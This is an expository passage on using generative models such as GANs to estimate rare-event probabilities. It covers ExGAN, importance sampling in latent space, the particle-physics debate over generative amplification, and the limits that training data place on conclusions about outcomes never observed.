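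ExGAN's totals differed from the requested ones by about 3% on average, but the probability attached to each total comes from the fitted distribution, not from the GAN. An event with a daily probability of 0.0001 happens about once every 27 years on average, and the training data covered seven years. The researchers tested ExGAN on later days whose totals were above the 95th percentile of the training totals, which does not check probabilities this small. The early GANs generated most of the final training set, so their errors could also affect the fit. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks theoretical guarantees.

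### Importance sampling in the latent space

Importance sampling, used in the section on discriminators to estimate normalising constants, can also reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability that a trained GAN produces a rare outcome. The user draws latent codes z from a distribution r that makes the outcome common, instead of from the prior p. Each sample with the outcome counts as p(z)/r(z), and every other sample counts as zero. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the probability.

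Suppose G(z) = z with a standard Gaussian prior. Then z exceeds 4.75 about one time in a million. If we sample from r instead, and r is a Gaussian with the same width centred on 4.75, half the samples exceed the threshold. About 540 samples then give a relative error of 10%, while plain counting needs about 100 million.

A suitable r is harder to find for a deep generator, because codes in several separate regions may produce the outcome. If the outcome in this example also included values below −4.75, samples from the same r would almost always miss half the probability, and the estimate would look just as stable. Even with a perfect r, the method estimates only the generator's probability, which includes any error from training.

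### Can generated samples add information?

Particle physicists have debated whether a GAN can provide more statistical information than its training data. Simulating collisions at the Large Hadron Collider is slow, so they would like to train a GAN on a small simulated sample and generate the rest with it.

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, trained a GAN on 100 points from a distribution with two peaks. They divided the range into intervals of equal probability and compared the fraction of points in each interval with the correct value. By this measure, 10,000 generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of intervals. They attribute the gain to interpolation by the smooth network, which evens out random fluctuations in the training sample. In a two-dimensional test, the improvement was greatest where data were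 dense, so it helps little with rare outcomes.

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argued that generated data cannot contain more information about the underlying physics than the training data. The GAN depends on the physics only through its training data, and processing data cannot add information about their source. They illustrated this with an idealised generator, a Gaussian fitted to 100 points drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the training points has a typical error of 0.1. The mean of a thousand generated points has a typical error of about 0.105, and generating more points never brings it below 0.1. The mean of a thousand real points would have a typical error of about 0.032.

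Matchev and colleagues accept that a GAN can improve an analysis that wastes information. A histogram, for example, does not use the fact that the true distribution is smooth. But physicists could build the assumption of smoothness into their analysis of the original data. Matchev and colleagues also warn that a GAN would be inadequate for estimating how often a detector produces rare false signals.

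The two results are compatible because Butter and colleagues compared their GAN with raw counts. *Calomplification* (2022), which tested a combined variational autoencoder and GAN trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers in a detector, supports this reading. The generated data described the fine detail of the distributions better than the training sample did, but added no global information, such as a better estimate of a mean.

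A smoothness assumption can greatly improve estimates of rare-event probabilities if it is correct. In *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) consider a Gaussian of known width fitted to 1,000 points, so that only its mean is uncertain. The fitted curve estimates the fraction of values between 0 and 0.5 as accurately as about 70,000 points would. By the same calculation, it gives the probability of a value above 4, which is about one in 32,000, to within about 13%, although most samples of 1,000 points contain no such value.

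But if one point in 1,000 came from a Gaussian five times as wide, the training data would look almost the same, and the fitted curve would underestimate the probability of values above 4 by a factor of nearly eight.

### Tests on newer physics models

A gain is useful only if physicists can tell how large it is. Matchev and colleagues had therefore called for a way to predict the error of generated data without knowing the true distribution. Bahl and colleagues estimate this error from the disagreement among several trained networks, or among several settings of one network's parameters. They then calculate how many real data points would give the same error.

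The test used points scattered around a ring in two dimensions and around its equivalent in four, divided by radius into 20 regions that each held 5% of the points. In the second region from the inside, the generated data were worth 2.6 times as much as the training data in two dimensions and 1.9 times as much in four. In the outermost region, they were worth less than the training data in two dimensions and close to nothing in four. The method correctly predicted this failure. An outcome with a 5% probability is hardly rare, so the result is a poor sign for outcomes thousands of times rarer.

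Bahl and colleagues had mixed results with simulated pairs of top quarks, using flow-matching networks rather than GANs. One of three networks gave a clear gain for pairs with a combined mass of 2 to 2.2 teraelectronvolts, which make up about 0.08% of the total. For a more complex process, two networks had estimated gains of about 10, but there were too few test data to confirm this. By a stricter test, which compared all the details of the simpler process across its full range, the generated data were worth only about 1% to 10% as much as the training data.

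Physicists have had far more success in rare regions when a network learns from known densities. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026), in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, trained a network to predict the amplitude, a quantity that largely determines how probable each collision is. They calculated its exact value for a million training collisions that produced a Z boson and a gluon. Only three of these had a Z boson with a momentum of 700 to 800 gigaelectronvolts perpendicular to the beam. The network's estimate of the total number of collisions in that range was as accurate as an estimate from about 60,000 simulated collisions there, 20,000 times the number in the training data. For the distribution within the range, the equivalent factor was about 2,700.

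The network had to learn only one smooth function, whereas a generative model must learn the whole distribution from samples. This result does not contradict Matchev and colleagues, who exclude methods that can query the true distribution directly. A GAN trained on photographs or rainfall maps cannot query the true distribution.

Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, found that extra generated data can improve statistical significance but not the resolution of the variables. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, conclude that generated data can add value if the true distribution is as smooth as the network assumes and the training data include all its important features. They consider these assumptions reasonable for well-understood simulations but not for experimental measurements,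 which may contain unknown features.

### Outcomes a generator never produces

If a generator has never produced an outcome, the user may have drawn too few samples. The generator may also be unable to produce it, because its latent codes are bounded or because it didn't learn to during training, or the outcome may be impossible in reality. Drawing more samples helps only in the first case. The GAN with bounded codes would never produce a value above 15, even in a trillion samples.

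GAN inversion can show that the generator is able to produce the outcome, but a failed search does not rule this out. Even if the search succeeds, the outcome may be impossible in reality.

The user needs outside knowledge, such as a law of physics, to conclude that an outcome cannot happen. Otherwise, the training data determine the upper limit on its probability. If seven years of daily rainfall maps contain no flood of a certain size, and the days are independent, the probability of such a flood could still be about 0.0012 per day, or once every 2.3 years. Generating a billion more maps would not lower this limit, but more real data or a justified assumption about the tail could.
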